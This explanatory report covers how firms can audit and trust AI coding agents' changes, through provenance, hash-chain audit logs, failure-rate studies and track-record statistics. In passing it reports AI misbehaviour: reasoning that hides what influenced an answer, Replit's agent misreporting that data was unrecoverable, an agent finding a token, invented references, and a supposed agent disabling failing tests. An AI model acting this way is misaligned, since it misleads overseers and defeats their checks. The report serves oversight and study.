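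Debian, which distributes a version of Linux, has taken a similar position. It voted in August to allow AI-assisted work and make disclosure optional, according to a report cited in The Next Web's *Torvalds joked that AI made Linux 7.3-rc2 this big, and nobody checked*. AI may also write parts of the kernel's record. According to Hackaday's *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (2026), developers have funding to use Meta's models to review patches and to write and edit commit messages, which are the kernel's main account of why each change was made.

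The kernel project has in effect decided that it doesn't need to know which process made a patch as long as a person takes responsibility for it. That is reasonable for a project whose maintainers read patches before accepting them and can't see what happens on a contributor's computer. A firm that releases changes without reading them does need to know. If it discovers that one sentence in a prompt leads an agent to omit payment labels, it has to find every change written under that prompt. It can do this because it runs the agent itself, so its systems can attach the agent's name and model version to each commit without relying on anyone to remember or to be honest.

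### Signed build provenance

Customers run a built program, not the source code the reviewer approved. If someone tampers with the build server, the installed program can be malicious even though the approved code is clean. Attackers did this to the American software company SolarWinds in 2020. An agent with access to the build server could cause a similar problem by accident, for example by installing a program it had built from an unapproved branch.

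Build provenance is meant to show which commit a program was built from. The build server calculates a hash of the finished program, a short string that changes if any part of the program does. It then writes a statement that the program with this hash came from a particular commit, and signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the server signed the statement and that nobody has altered it since.

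Three open-source projects provide most of the parts:

- in-toto defines a format for such statements, and lets a firm specify which steps must happen, in what order and who may carry out each one.
- SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how far to trust a build. At level 1, provenance exists. At level 2, a hosted build service signs it. At level 3, the service also isolates each build and keeps the signing key out of reach of the build's own steps.
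- Sigstore issues signing certificates that expire after about ten minutes and are tied to an account, then enters each signature in a public log.

The difference between levels 2 and 3 matters for agents because an agent that can edit the build instructions controls the build's steps, and at level 2 those steps might be able to reach the signing key and sign a false statement. With Sigstore's short-lived certificates, a firm also doesn't need to keep a permanent key, which an agent might find, as the agent at PocketOS found a token.

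A release system can also use provenance to decide which programs to release. The test server can sign a statement that commit X passed the tests, and the review system can sign one that the code owner approved it. The release system then blocks any program that lacks either statement. For the payment fix, every signature would be valid, because the shop did test, approve and build that code. A signature shows who made a statement and that nobody has changed it, but it doesn't show whether the tests were good enough.

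### A hash chain with three entries

The audit trail also needs protection, since the people with the most reason to alter it may work at the firm. A common method is a hash chain, in which each entry's hash depends on the previous entry's hash. Real systems use a function such as SHA-256, which is impractical to compute by hand, so this example uses a toy version that multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the number in the new entry, and keeps the last three digits.

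| Entry | Number recorded | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent opens a pull request | 318 | 7 × 0 + 318 = 318 | 318 |
| 2. Employee approves it | 27 | 7 × 318 + 27 = 2,253 | 253 |
| 3. Release starts, % of traffic | 1 | 7 × 253 + 1 = 1,772 | 772 |

Employee 27 is a trainee who shouldn't have approved payment code. After the double charges come to light, somebody changes the 27 to 41, the code owner's number. The calculation for entry 2 now gives 267, which doesn't match the stored 253. The forger can replace the 253 with 267, but then entry 3 should be 870, not 772, so he can replace that too. The chain is then consistent, and nothing in it reveals the forgery.

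So the last hash has to be stored somewhere the forger can't reach. If the shop sends it to an outside auditor every hour, she has 772 on file and can see that the chain now ends in 870. She would also notice if somebody deleted entry 3, which would leave a valid chain that ends in 253.

The toy version is easy to cheat, because changing 27 to 1,027 also gives 253. SHA-256 has 2²⁵⁶ possible results, and nobody has found a practical way to produce a second text with the same hash as a given one. Large public logs such as Sigstore's arrange the hashes in a tree instead of a line. Checking that a log of a million entries contains a particular one then takes about 20 hashes instead of a million.

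Hashes can't reveal an event that nobody recorded. If an engineer turns on retries in a live control panel that isn't connected to the log, the hash chain stays the same and every check still succeeds. The chain also can't show that an entry was true when someone wrote it.

To find missing events, a team has to compare the audit trail with the system itself. Every night, a separate program could list the hash of each running program and the value of each live setting, then look for the entry that explains each one. If retries are on and no entry records who turned them on, the change bypassed the audit trail. A nightly check still misses a setting that somebody changed at noon and changed back at one o'clock, unless the control panel keeps its own log.

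### The agent's stated reasoning

Google requires its operations agents to log their chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts. The log includes the signals the agent used, the causes it considered, its reasons for choosing an action and its confidence. Papapanagiotou and colleagues argue that this text, combined with the control plane's traces of each action, makes every autonomous decision "fully auditable".

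This may well be right for actions. The control plane carries out each command, so its trace doesn't depend on what the agent writes. The reasoning is weaker evidence, because a model can produce a plausible account that omits what influenced its answer. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with hints about the answer and looked at cases where a hint had changed the model's choice. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. Those models are old now, but there is little reason to assume the problem has gone away. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its newest model's reasoning had become harder to monitor.

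The reasoning is still worth keeping. Suppose the payment agent wrote, "No confirmation arrived, so the provider did not process the charge." An engineer who reads that sentence can spot the false assumption behind the fault in seconds and search for it in the agent's other work. A written plan to disable a failing test would also be a strong reason to investigate. But finding no such text is poor evidence that nothing was wrong, especially if the agent's training rewarded reasoning that looks innocent.

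Qi and colleagues warn that explanations can make a system easier to audit but can also lead people to trust it too much if the explanations don't match what the system did. A fluent paragraph about provider delays might reassure a busy reviewer who would have looked harder at two bare lines of code.

Kim and colleagues report from their work at Disney that engineers trust structured evidence rather than narrative explanations. Each of AURA's findings comes with a severity, a proposed cause and examples from viewers' sessions. Ordinary programs then check that every session the agent cites exists in its input, and that every file it refers to exists in the code. Invented references were common enough that the team built this layer of software to catch them. The checks can't catch a wrong conclusion drawn from real evidence. The payment agent would have passed them, because the provider really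 was slow.

### When nobody can repeat the run

An investigator might hope to test the agent's account by giving it the same task again. Even with the same model and prompt, the output can vary from run to run. If the payment agent forgets the unique label in 20% of its attempts, a single repeat has an 80% chance of including it, and the investigator might wrongly conclude that the model wasn't at fault. To have a 95% chance of seeing the mistake at least once, she needs 14 runs:

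1 − 0.8¹⁴ ≈ 95.6%

A reviewer can't rerun the agent once the company that made its model has withdrawn it. The record therefore has to contain the agent's actual output at each step and every tool's reply, so that the reviewer can follow what happened without running anything.

She can't answer "what if" questions, such as whether the agent would have included the label if its instructions had mentioned double charges. She can try the question on the model that replaced it, which helps prevent the next fault, but she would learn little from it about the old one. A firm that cares about these answers could use an open-weight model, which anyone can download, and keep a copy of it with the software that ran it.

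### Which fields the agent should not write

If an agent writes its own record, a mistake in its work can produce a matching mistake in the record. Replit's agent wrongly told its user that deleted data could not be recovered. Models can also misidentify their own version unless their instructions include its name.

Nearly every field in the payment record can come from a system other than the agent. The monitoring system writes the alert and the metrics. The access system supplies the agent's identity. A gateway, a program through which all the agent's traffic passes, can save the model version, the instructions and every tool call. The version control system holds the change, the test server holds the test results, and the review system holds the approval. The release system logs the rollout and the reversal. The agent should have no permission to edit any of these records.

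The agent therefore supplies only its explanation, which includes a list of what it couldn't test. Under the kernel's documentation, AI assistants that fix bugs should provide such a list, because maintainers waste too much time on untested fixes. The shop should store the explanation, including the list, and label it as the agent's own statements.

With this arrangement, premise 6 holds fairly well for who did what, as long as something regularly compares the record with the live system. It holds less well for why, because the shop can establish what the agent was asked to do and what it had read, but any account of how these led to two lines of faulty code is still partly a guess.

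### What the law requires

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires companies listed in the United States to assess their internal controls over financial reporting, and larger companies must have an outside auditor check the assessment. The Act doesn't specifically cover pull requests, but in practice auditors examine how a company changes its accounting-related software. They expect evidence that someone tested and approved each change, and that no one person can both write a change and release it. Meta excludes this software from automatic approval, so it doesn't have to persuade an auditor that a risk score and a language model can replace a second person.

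Having one agent write a change and another approve it might not provide independent review. If one engineer controls both agents, she can get anything released, whatever names appear in the record. To expose this, the audit trail would have to show who can edit each agent's instructions.

Auditors often test a sample of changes. If 1% of a firm's changes lacked approval, a sample of 25 would include at least one unapproved change only 22% of the time (1 − 0.99²⁵). With a machine-readable trail, an auditor can test every change. She still has to take the list of changes from the production system, because a change that bypassed the approval process won't appear in that process's records.

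Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and must support monitoring after the system is on sale. Companies that supply or use such systems have to keep the logs for at least six months. These requirements were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

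The shop's maintenance agent almost certainly falls outside Article 12, since repairing an online checkout isn't on the list. An agent that keeps an electricity network running might be covered if it counts as a safety component of critical infrastructure. The article can also matter indirectly. A bank's credit-scoring system is high-risk even if the agent that changes its code isn't, and the bank may have to show whether the change was a substantial modification.

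Even where Article 12 applies, it requires less than the record in the table. It doesn't require hash chains or signatures, and it requires the names of the people who checked a result only for certain remote biometric identification systems. PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard, is closer to the shop's situation. It applies by contract rather than by law, and it requires firms within its scope to control changes to their payment software and keep audit logs for at least a year.

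## How often AI-made changes fail

A firm with a complete audit trail can count how many of its agents' changes failed, once it has decided what counts as a failure.

### Four kinds of failure

Researchers have counted at least four kinds of events: incidents, reverts, urgent repairs and later rework. A revert is a code change that cancels an earlier one. An urgent repair is a rollback, patch or changed setting that engineers rush out because a release caused problems. Later rework is any further edit to the same code, whether or not anything was wrong with it.

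Between Monday and Thursday, the payment fix caused 2,595 double charges but none of these events. On Thursday evening the shop made an urgent repair by reinstalling the old version. The engineer on call may have declared an incident. If she later adds a unique label to each payment, that counts as rework, and nobody reverts the original commit. A study that counted only reverts would record the payment fix as a success.

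A harmful change may never lead to any of the four. For example, an agent's edit might let anyone who guesses a URL read customers' home addresses. If nobody at the shop notices, the code could remain for years.

### Change failure rate

The usual measure is the change failure rate, the share of released changes that cause a failure needing repair. If a team releases 1,000 changes in a month and 30 cause such failures, the rate is 3%.

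The failure rate depends heavily on what counts as a failure. According to paddo, the payments company Stripe released its payment software 5,978 times in a year and automatically rolled back 1,100 of those releases. If every rollback is a failure, the rate is 18.4%. If only faults that noticeably affect customers count, the rate is probably far lower, since Stripe kept its reliability above 99.999%. Stripe hasn't said how many of the rollbacks were false alarms.

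As with the test gate, more changes mean more failures even if the failure rate stays the same. This table is based on an assumed repair time of four hours per failure.

| | Before agents | Twice the changes, same rate | Twice the changes, half the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes per month | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Change failure rate | 3% | 3% | 1.5% |
| Failures per month | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| Hours of repair per month | 120 | 240 | 120 |

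A firm that doubles its output therefore has to halve its failure rate just to stay where it was.

### A company that doubled its output

In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. They used records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, when about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work.

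The quality measures changed little. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat, and the revert rate fell slightly. In the one or two weeks after an AI-written change was merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository.

The revert rate in this study is the share of pull requests that are reverts, so it doesn't measure how often developers reverted AI-written changes. It also falls when the number of other pull requests grows faster than the number of reverts. He and colleagues estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, each developer produced 1.8 times as many pull requests as before and 1.4 times as many reverts. The revert rate therefore fell by about 22% (1.4 / 1.8 ≈ 0.78), while reverts per developer rose by 40%.

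Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, faster than pull requests as a whole. Developers may have been clearing a backlog of old faults, or repairing new ones that AI had introduced. He and colleagues couldn't tell which because they lacked data from the company's issue tracker.

Over the same period, the share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Reverts did not jump, though they probably would have if human reviewers had been stopping many serious faults that the AI reviewers missed. He and colleagues claim only to have found evidence against a sudden drop in quality, because their measures miss incidents and slower damage. That caution seems right, and the company was also an unusually favourable place for AI, with many new repositories and no limit on what developers could spend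 on the tools.

### Agents' pull requests in public repositories

Most other research uses public code, where anyone can follow a change after it merges. Much of this research relies on AIDev, a dataset of 932,791 pull requests that five coding agents opened on GitHub up to August 2025, plus 6,618 opened by people.

Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, looked for later pull requests that repaired a merged one. In repositories with at least 500 stars (GitHub users' bookmarks), they searched the 30 days after each merge for a bug fix that edited one of the same files. They found a candidate fix for 22.9% of the AI agents' merged pull requests. Two researchers labelled a sample of the candidates, and an AI model judged the rest. A later fix repaired something the original change had introduced in 4.5% of the agents' pull requests. Most of the candidates edited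 the same file without repairing the original change.

In the months with data on both groups, 3.68% of agents' merges needed such a fix (74 of 2,012), compared with 2.34% of people's (95 of 4,063), a difference of about 13 per 1,000 merges. Within the same repositories, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' merges (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39).

The comparison may be unfair to the agents. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues looked for fixes among the pull requests in their dataset, and AIDev has only about eight human pull requests for each repository that has any. Popular projects usually get far more in six months, so many human-written fixes are probably missing. People made 89% of the recorded fixes to human-written code, while the agent that wrote the original code made 70% of the recorded fixes to agent-written code. Missing human fixes would therefore lower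 the human rate more than the agents' rate, and could account for some or all of the gap.

Other researchers measure how long new code lasts before someone changes it. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) followed 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged AIDev pull requests until the end of 2025. By then, developers had changed 28.0% of the agents' lines and 34.5% of the human lines, counting every pull request equally. At any given moment, an agent's line was about 17% less likely to be changed than a human line in the same repository.

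If every line counts equally instead, the difference is no longer statistically significant, because a few huge pull requests dominate the result. Rahman and colleagues illustrate this with one pull request that adds 10,000 lines, all reformatted a week later, and 99 others that add ten lines each and never change. In this example, 91% of the lines changed but only 1% of the pull requests did.

In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) followed a different set of 182 projects from May 2025 to May 2026. They also found that agents' code changed about as often as people's overall, but its rate of corrective changes, such as bug fixes and reverts, was 46% higher. Agents' code needed more maintenance in projects that merged more work without review, roughly 6% more for each additional 10 percentage points of unreviewed merges. Review may have been catching faults,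 but projects that skip review may also be careless in other ways.

These results depend on how the data is analysed. In a later paper, *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026), the same team analysed its data in 88 ways. In nearly all of them, code from four agents that work under a developer's supervision lasted at least as long as human code. In 15 of 22 analyses across repositories, developers changed code from Devin, an agent that works with less supervision, sooner than human code. Those analyses treated every line as independent, but one commit often changes hundreds of lines at once. After the researchers corrected for this, a difference remained in only three of the 22, no more than they got by shuffling the labels at random.

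They also repeated the methods of five published studies on their own data, and each study's result changed when they altered a single choice. Xia and Miller's finding about corrective changes, for example, depended on how a program sorted later commits by purpose. One set of keyword rules sorted commits badly because it searched for "auth" (for "authentication") to find security work, which also matched the "Co-authored-by" line that agents add to their commits. This made it look as if agents' code attracted much more preventive work than people's.

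Even if we could measure perfectly how long code lasts, we would learn little about failures in production. A line may last because it works or because nobody has looked at it, and developers often change good code to add a feature. The 3.68% and 2.34% from Takerngsaksiri and colleagues are closer to a change failure rate, but many public projects don't run a live service, so a fix in one of them may not have followed an incident.

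### What developers and managers report

*State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), from Google's DORA research programme, draws on nearly 5,000 survey responses collected in June and July of that year from people who build software. DORA measures instability by combining the change failure rate with the share of releases that are unplanned repairs. The analyst firm RedMonk quotes DORA's researchers as estimating that, of two otherwise similar people, the one who uses AI more will report more instability. That person will also report better code quality and more time spent on valuable work.

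Both answers can be true. A team might write better code and still have more trouble releasing it, for example if it bundles more changes into each release. But DORA's figures can't show whether this happens. They come from people's own estimates, and 90% of respondents already used AI, so the comparison is mostly between heavier and lighter users. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget that its researchers measure effects in standard deviations. These show how one group compares with another, so a firm can't convert them into a number of failed releases.

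New Relic's *The 2026 State of AI Coding* (2026) surveyed 200 American managers and executives at companies that use AI to write software. New Relic sells monitoring tools, and the report concludes that monitoring is essential for AI-written code. According to *AI code praised in review, but faults rise in production* (Tarre, 2026), 78% of respondents reported more incidents after AI-written code went live, and 74% said at least a quarter of it had needed significant rework. Yet 94% rated AI-written code above human code during review.

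The 78% is the share of managers who reported more incidents, not the share of changes that failed or the percentage by which incidents rose. If every company had doubled its releases at a constant failure rate, nearly all the managers could truthfully have reported more incidents. The survey also has no comparison group, because every respondent's company was using AI.

### Faros's measurements

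Faros AI sells software that measures the work of engineering teams. Its *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) uses two years of customer records, covering 22,000 developers and 4,000 teams, to compare high AI adoption with low adoption. The report's most quoted finding is that 31.3% more changes merged without any review. This is a relative increase, so if 10% of merges had gone unreviewed before, the figure would rise to about 13%.

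Faros also found that incidents per pull request rose by 242.7% and monthly incidents by 57.9%. These figures are hard to reconcile. If incidents are 1.579 times as frequent and incidents per pull request are 3.427 times as high, the number of pull requests must have changed by a factor of

1.579 / 3.427 ≈ 0.46

so it would have fallen by more than half. Yet Faros reports that output rose, including a 16.2% increase in its pull request merge rate. The explanation may be that Faros averaged the ratios of many teams, since a few small teams with a bad month can raise such an average a lot. Faros itself warns that its ratio isn't a probability, because one pull request can be linked to several incidents and some incidents have other causes.

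Faros' newer figures look very different. *The AI code quality mirage* (2026) reports that incidents per pull request rose only 14.5% over the most recent 12 months, but monthly incidents rose 125.4%. Both figures can be correct if the number of pull requests roughly doubled (2.254 / 1.145 ≈ 1.97). Most of the extra incidents would then come from the larger number of changes, as in the middle column of the earlier table, and a small share from a higher failure rate.

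The increase in unreviewed merges is now 76.3%. The article doesn't make clear whether their number or their share of all merges rose by that much. If their number did, and pull requests nearly doubled, the share without review fell slightly.

Unlike the studies of public code, Faros's data come from working companies and include real incidents. But as paddo points out, neither Faros nor New Relic links individual changes to later failures. Their figures therefore can't show whether the unreviewed changes caused the extra incidents, or whether AI-written changes fail more often than human ones.

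### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from measuring different events, but four other problems would remain even if everyone counted the same thing.

Teams choose which tasks to give to agents. In this invented example, an agent fails more often than the engineers on both kinds of task but has a lower overall failure rate because it gets most of the routine work.

| | Routine tasks that fail | Hard tasks that fail | All tasks that fail |
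|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 18 of 900 (2%) | 10 of 100 (10%) | 28 of 1,000 (2.8%) |
| Engineers | 3 of 300 (1%) | 42 of 700 (6%) | 45 of 1,000 (4.5%) |

RADAR accepts only low-risk diffs, so its low incident rate at Meta doesn't show how often riskier changes would fail. Reviewers also choose which changes to review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that, in public projects that merge some work without review, 69% of agents' changes to tests went unreviewed, but only 25% of their bug fixes did. The unreviewed changes were probably safer to begin with, so a low failure rate among them wouldn't show that review is unnecessary.

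Authorship labels are also unreliable. When the team behind *Will It Survive?* checked 325 pull requests that AIDev attributes to agents, it found that people had made all the substantial changes in 6% and shared the work in another 22%. The opposite error, human-labelled code that AI helped to write, is harder to detect and makes the two groups look more alike. Suppose AI-written changes fail 4% of the time and human ones 2%, but AI wrote 30% of the changes labelled human. The human group then appears to fail at

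0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 4% = 2.6%

and agents seem about 1.5 times as likely to fail instead of twice as likely.

Reverts miss many faults, especially those that take time to cause visible harm. For a bad change to appear as a revert, somebody has to notice the harm, trace it to that change, and choose a revert over another repair. If the chances of these steps are 60%, 70% and 30%, then 100 bad changes lead to about 13 reverts. If agents then make patches so easy to write that engineers choose a revert only 15% of the time, the number of bad changes could double to 200 and still lead to about 13 reverts. A flat revert rate like the one He and colleagues found is therefore compatible with quality getting worse.

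Finally, nearly all these studies count only merged changes, after tests and reviewers have removed some of the bad ones. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) found that projects merged 71.5% of 33,596 pull requests by agents. Projects turn down pull requests for many reasons, such as the problem already being fixed. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a study in which 35.7% of agents' rejected pull requests were clear failures by the agent. If the same share applied here, clear failures that never merged would make up about 10% of everything the agents proposed (0.285 × 0.357), about twice the 4.5% of merged changes that later needed a verified fix. The two figures come from different samples, so this is only a rough estimate. But it suggests that failure rates would be higher at a firm that stops reading its agents' changes than in projects where people still decide what to merge.

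### A fair comparison

To find out whether agents' changes fail more often than people's, a firm could randomly assign tasks that either could do to an agent or a person. All the changes would go through the same tests and staged rollout, and reviewers wouldn't know who wrote them. The firm would then follow every change for several months and count the harm to customers, regardless of how engineers repaired it.

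A firm that wants to release agents' changes without human review needs a different experiment, using the same random split that would test RADAR's AI reviewer. Of the changes that pass every automated check, a random half would go to a human reviewer and the rest straight to the staged rollout. The firm would then compare the harm per 1,000 changes in each half. Changes that the reviewer rejected would still count toward the number of changes in that half, because the reviewer is there to prevent bad releases.

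None of the studies above does either. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues come closest to the first, because they compare agents and people in the same repositories over the same months. But they did not assign tasks at random, and they counted fixes rather than harm. He and colleagues mention a controlled experiment that found no penalty when developers later built on code written with AI help. That experiment tested how easy the code was to maintain, not how often it fails in production.

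Large companies could run the second experiment quickly. By the formula used earlier for canaries, detecting a rise in the failure rate from 2% to 3% requires about 3,000 changes in each half. RACER, Meta's maintenance agent, merges about 3,000 diffs a week, so Meta could collect enough changes in two weeks and then wait for slow faults to appear. Detecting a rise in serious incidents from 1 to 2 per 1,000 changes requires about 18,500 changes in each half, or 12 weeks at RACER's rate. A small firm whose agent makes 20 fixes a month would need 25 years to detect even the rise from 2% to 3%.

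## How a track record justifies more or less autonomy

A small firm can't wait 25 years for an experiment, so it will probably judge its agent by the agent's record. If the agent has made several hundred changes without an incident, the firm lets it do more without asking. This assumes that a good record predicts good performance (premise 7). How well it does so depends on how many changes the record contains and how closely future changes resemble them.

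### The rule of three

Suppose an agent causes an incident in a share p of its changes. The chance of n changes in a row without an incident is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest incident rate that would still produce such a clean run one time in 20:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If n changes have caused no incidents, the 95% upper bound on the incident rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Medical researchers use it when a trial finds no cases of a particular side effect, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30 patients.

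| Changes without an incident | Upper bound on the incident rate | Time needed at 10 changes a day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 3 days |
| 300 | 1% | 1 month |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 months |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 | 8 years |

The bound isn't an estimate of the rate, since an agent with 300 clean changes might have a true rate of 0.9% or of zero, and the record is consistent with both. After one incident, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7. The shop would need about 47,000 changes to show a rate below 1 in 10,000, which takes 13 years at ten a day.

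### Meta's 60 clean days

According to Adams and colleagues, a RACER runbook needs a clean 60-day record before RADAR can approve its diffs. The record must show no production incidents, a low revert rate, a low rate of rejection by human reviewers, and a minimum number of landed diffs. The minimum is meant to provide statistical confidence, but they don't give the number.

The more diffs a runbook lands without an incident, the lower the bound on its incident rate. A runbook that lands 10 diffs a day has landed 600 after 60 days, so a clean record bounds its incident rate at 0.5%. At 2,000 a day, it has landed 120,000, and the bound is 0.0025%. A runbook that lands one diff a week has landed only eight or nine in that time, so even with a clean record its incident rate could be as high as about 30%.

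The difference is smaller if Meta cares about the number of incidents. At the upper bound, the slower runbook would cause three incidents in its next 600 diffs, and the faster one three in its next 120,000. After 60 days without an incident, the upper bound for the next 60 days is therefore about three incidents at either volume.

A firm with many runbooks will also promote some that were just lucky. Suppose 100 runbooks each land 10 diffs a day, and 1 diff in 500 causes an incident. About 30 of the runbooks will go 60 days without an incident (0.998⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.30). They are no better than the other 70, and together they will cause about 36 incidents in the next 60 days.

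### What the bound assumes

The rule of three assumes that the changes are alike. Of the shop agent's 600 clean changes, perhaps 594 edited log messages and six affected payments. Drug researchers face the same problem with small groups of patients, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* recommends applying the rule to each group separately. For six payment changes, the exact formula gives an upper bound of 39% on the failure rate, so the shop has very little evidence about how well the agent handles payments.

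The bound also holds only if the changes fail independently. A runbook may make the same edit in 30 places, and an edit that is wrong in one place is probably wrong in most of them. If the 600 changes consist of 20 such batches, they are closer to 20 trials than to 600, and the bound rises from 0.5% to about 14%. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako, 2022) warns that ignoring even slight correlations between failures can, in the worst case, lead to dangerously optimistic claims.

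A track record reliably predicts future failure rates only if future changes come from the same mix as past ones. Giving an agent more autonomy tends to alter that mix, because a team that trusts its agent gives it harder work. Suppose the agent fails on 0.1% of routine tasks and 4% of hard ones. Its overall failure rate rises from about 0.3% when 5% of its tasks are hard to about 1.7% when 40% are, even though the agent is no worse at either kind of task.

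Promotion also removes the person who stopped some of the bad changes. If an engineer rejects 3% of the agent's proposals as harmful and the rest cause no incidents, the agent's record is clean, but without her about 3% of its proposals would have caused harm. Meta's condition about human rejections partly addresses this. A firm could go further and count every harmful proposal as a failure, even if nobody released it.

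Finally, a track record includes only the failures that somebody notices. The payment fix would have counted as a clean change for three days. If the shop notices only one failure in ten, a record with no incidents bounds the true failure rate at 30/n instead of 3/n. And if a fault typically takes a month to cause visible harm, a 60-day record is little evidence that changes made in the last 30 days are free of it.

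### Rare and severe failures

A clean record is mainly evidence about common faults, but much of a firm's expected loss may come from rare ones. Suppose 1 change in 1,000 causes a fault that costs the shop £500, and 1 in 20,000 deletes data at a cost of £2 million. The common fault costs an average of 50p per change and the rare one £100. Yet the rare fault has only a 3% chance of occurring in 600 changes.

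Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, made a general argument about such failures. Some aircraft systems must have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Suppose an observer knows nothing about a program beforehand and then sees it run for a time t₀ without failing. The chance that it runs for a further time t without failing is

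t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half. An observer must therefore have already seen a billion failure-free hours, about 114,000 years for one machine, to have an even chance of seeing a billion more.

If a development method has succeeded in all n projects so far, and nothing else is known about its success rate, the chance that the next project succeeds is (n + 1) / (n + 2). The same reasoning applies to an agent if each change is treated as a project. After 600 clean changes, the next has a 99.8% chance of being clean, but the chance that the next 600 are all clean is only about 50%.

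The shop has some prior knowledge, since it knows its tests and has seen similar agents at work. Littlewood and Strigini accept that strong prior beliefs can support stronger conclusions, but they say those beliefs also need evidence. They found little such evidence for most development methods.

Fixing faults as they appear helps less and less, because the common ones appear first. In tests of one command and control system, the average time between failures rose 3.6-fold from the 40th failure to the 130th, but total testing time rose nearly 12-fold. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so the shop can't rewrite the agent's prompt after an incident and continue counting from the old total.

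In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) concluded that the basic argument still held. Faster computers had made far longer simulated tests possible, but this made it more important to ask whether the tests could detect a wrong answer. A shop that replayed a million checkouts with the original stand-in for the payment provider would still miss errors in how it handles lost confirmations, because the stand-in never charges a card and then loses the confirmation.

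Other researchers have since studied how to use expert judgement without relying on it too much. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) starts from the point that people can rarely be certain of a claim about reliability. In conservative Bayesian inference, an expert states only a few beliefs that she can defend. The method then considers every prior distribution consistent with those beliefs and uses the one that gives the least favourable result, as *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains.

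Suppose the shop's engineer is 80% sure that the agent causes an incident in no more than 1 change in 10,000, and the shop can tolerate up to 1 in 1,000. The least favourable assumption is that the rate is exactly 1 in 10,000 if she is right and just over 1 in 1,000 if she is wrong. An intolerable agent is then as hard as possible to detect. After n clean changes, her confidence that the rate is tolerable should be at least

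0.8 × 0.9999ⁿ / (0.8 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.2 × 0.999ⁿ)

Her guaranteed confidence rises to 87% after 600 changes and 98% after 3,000. But if the shop can tolerate only 1 in 10,000, it stays at 80% however long the clean record is. The worst case is then a rate just above that limit, which produces clean records almost as often as a rate just below it.

Whether a set of beliefs is cautious depends on what is being estimated. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) shows that beliefs chosen to be pessimistic about one measure of reliability can give optimistic results for another. A firm deciding whether to give an AI more autonomy probably wants to know the chance of no incidents over the coming months. Salako (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculates worst-case values for this kind of probability.

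### What a new model does to the old record

Suppose the agent has made 3,000 clean changes and the shop then switches it to a newer model. The new model may be better overall but still make a mistake the old one never made. Ge, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents*, a survey of 355 papers, that a change to a prompt, model or interface can affect behaviour that developers had already accepted. They also found less evidence from sustained operation than from controlled tests.

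The old record is still useful if the firm has good reason to think the new version is no worse. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) calculates how useful it is for a self-driving vehicle that moves to a setting with fewer hazardous situations. With 200 failure-free trials in the new setting and none from the old one, confidence in the vehicle's safety is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free trials from the old setting raises this to 89.9%. Further old trials would add very little, because the assumptions about how the two settings compare limit how high the confidence can go.

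When the agent's model changes, the shop needs new evidence of the agent's judgement, but some of its other evidence still applies. If engineers have rehearsed a rollback of the checkout 20 times, they can expect it to work whichever model wrote the faulty code.

The shop also has to know when the model has changed. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) design agents that propose repairs in industrial plants. In *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, they warn that providers may change cloud models without notice. They recommend pinning the model (specifying an exact version) and logging that version with every decision. The shop can then keep a separate track record for each version.

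Vyas and colleagues also recommend replaying recorded faults whenever the model changes. A separate checker, such as a simulation of the plant, tests whether each proposed action is acceptable. Checking the action is better than comparing the new model's text with the old answer, since two good answers may look different. If the shop replays 300 past cases and the new model handles all of them well, the upper bound on its failure rate for similar cases is 1%. But replay covers only situations the shop has already met.

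The shop can also test the new version on current cases in shadow mode, recording its proposals without carrying them out. If the old and new versions agree on 950 of 1,000 cases, engineers can concentrate on the other 50. They should also read some of the 950, because both versions may make the same mistake.

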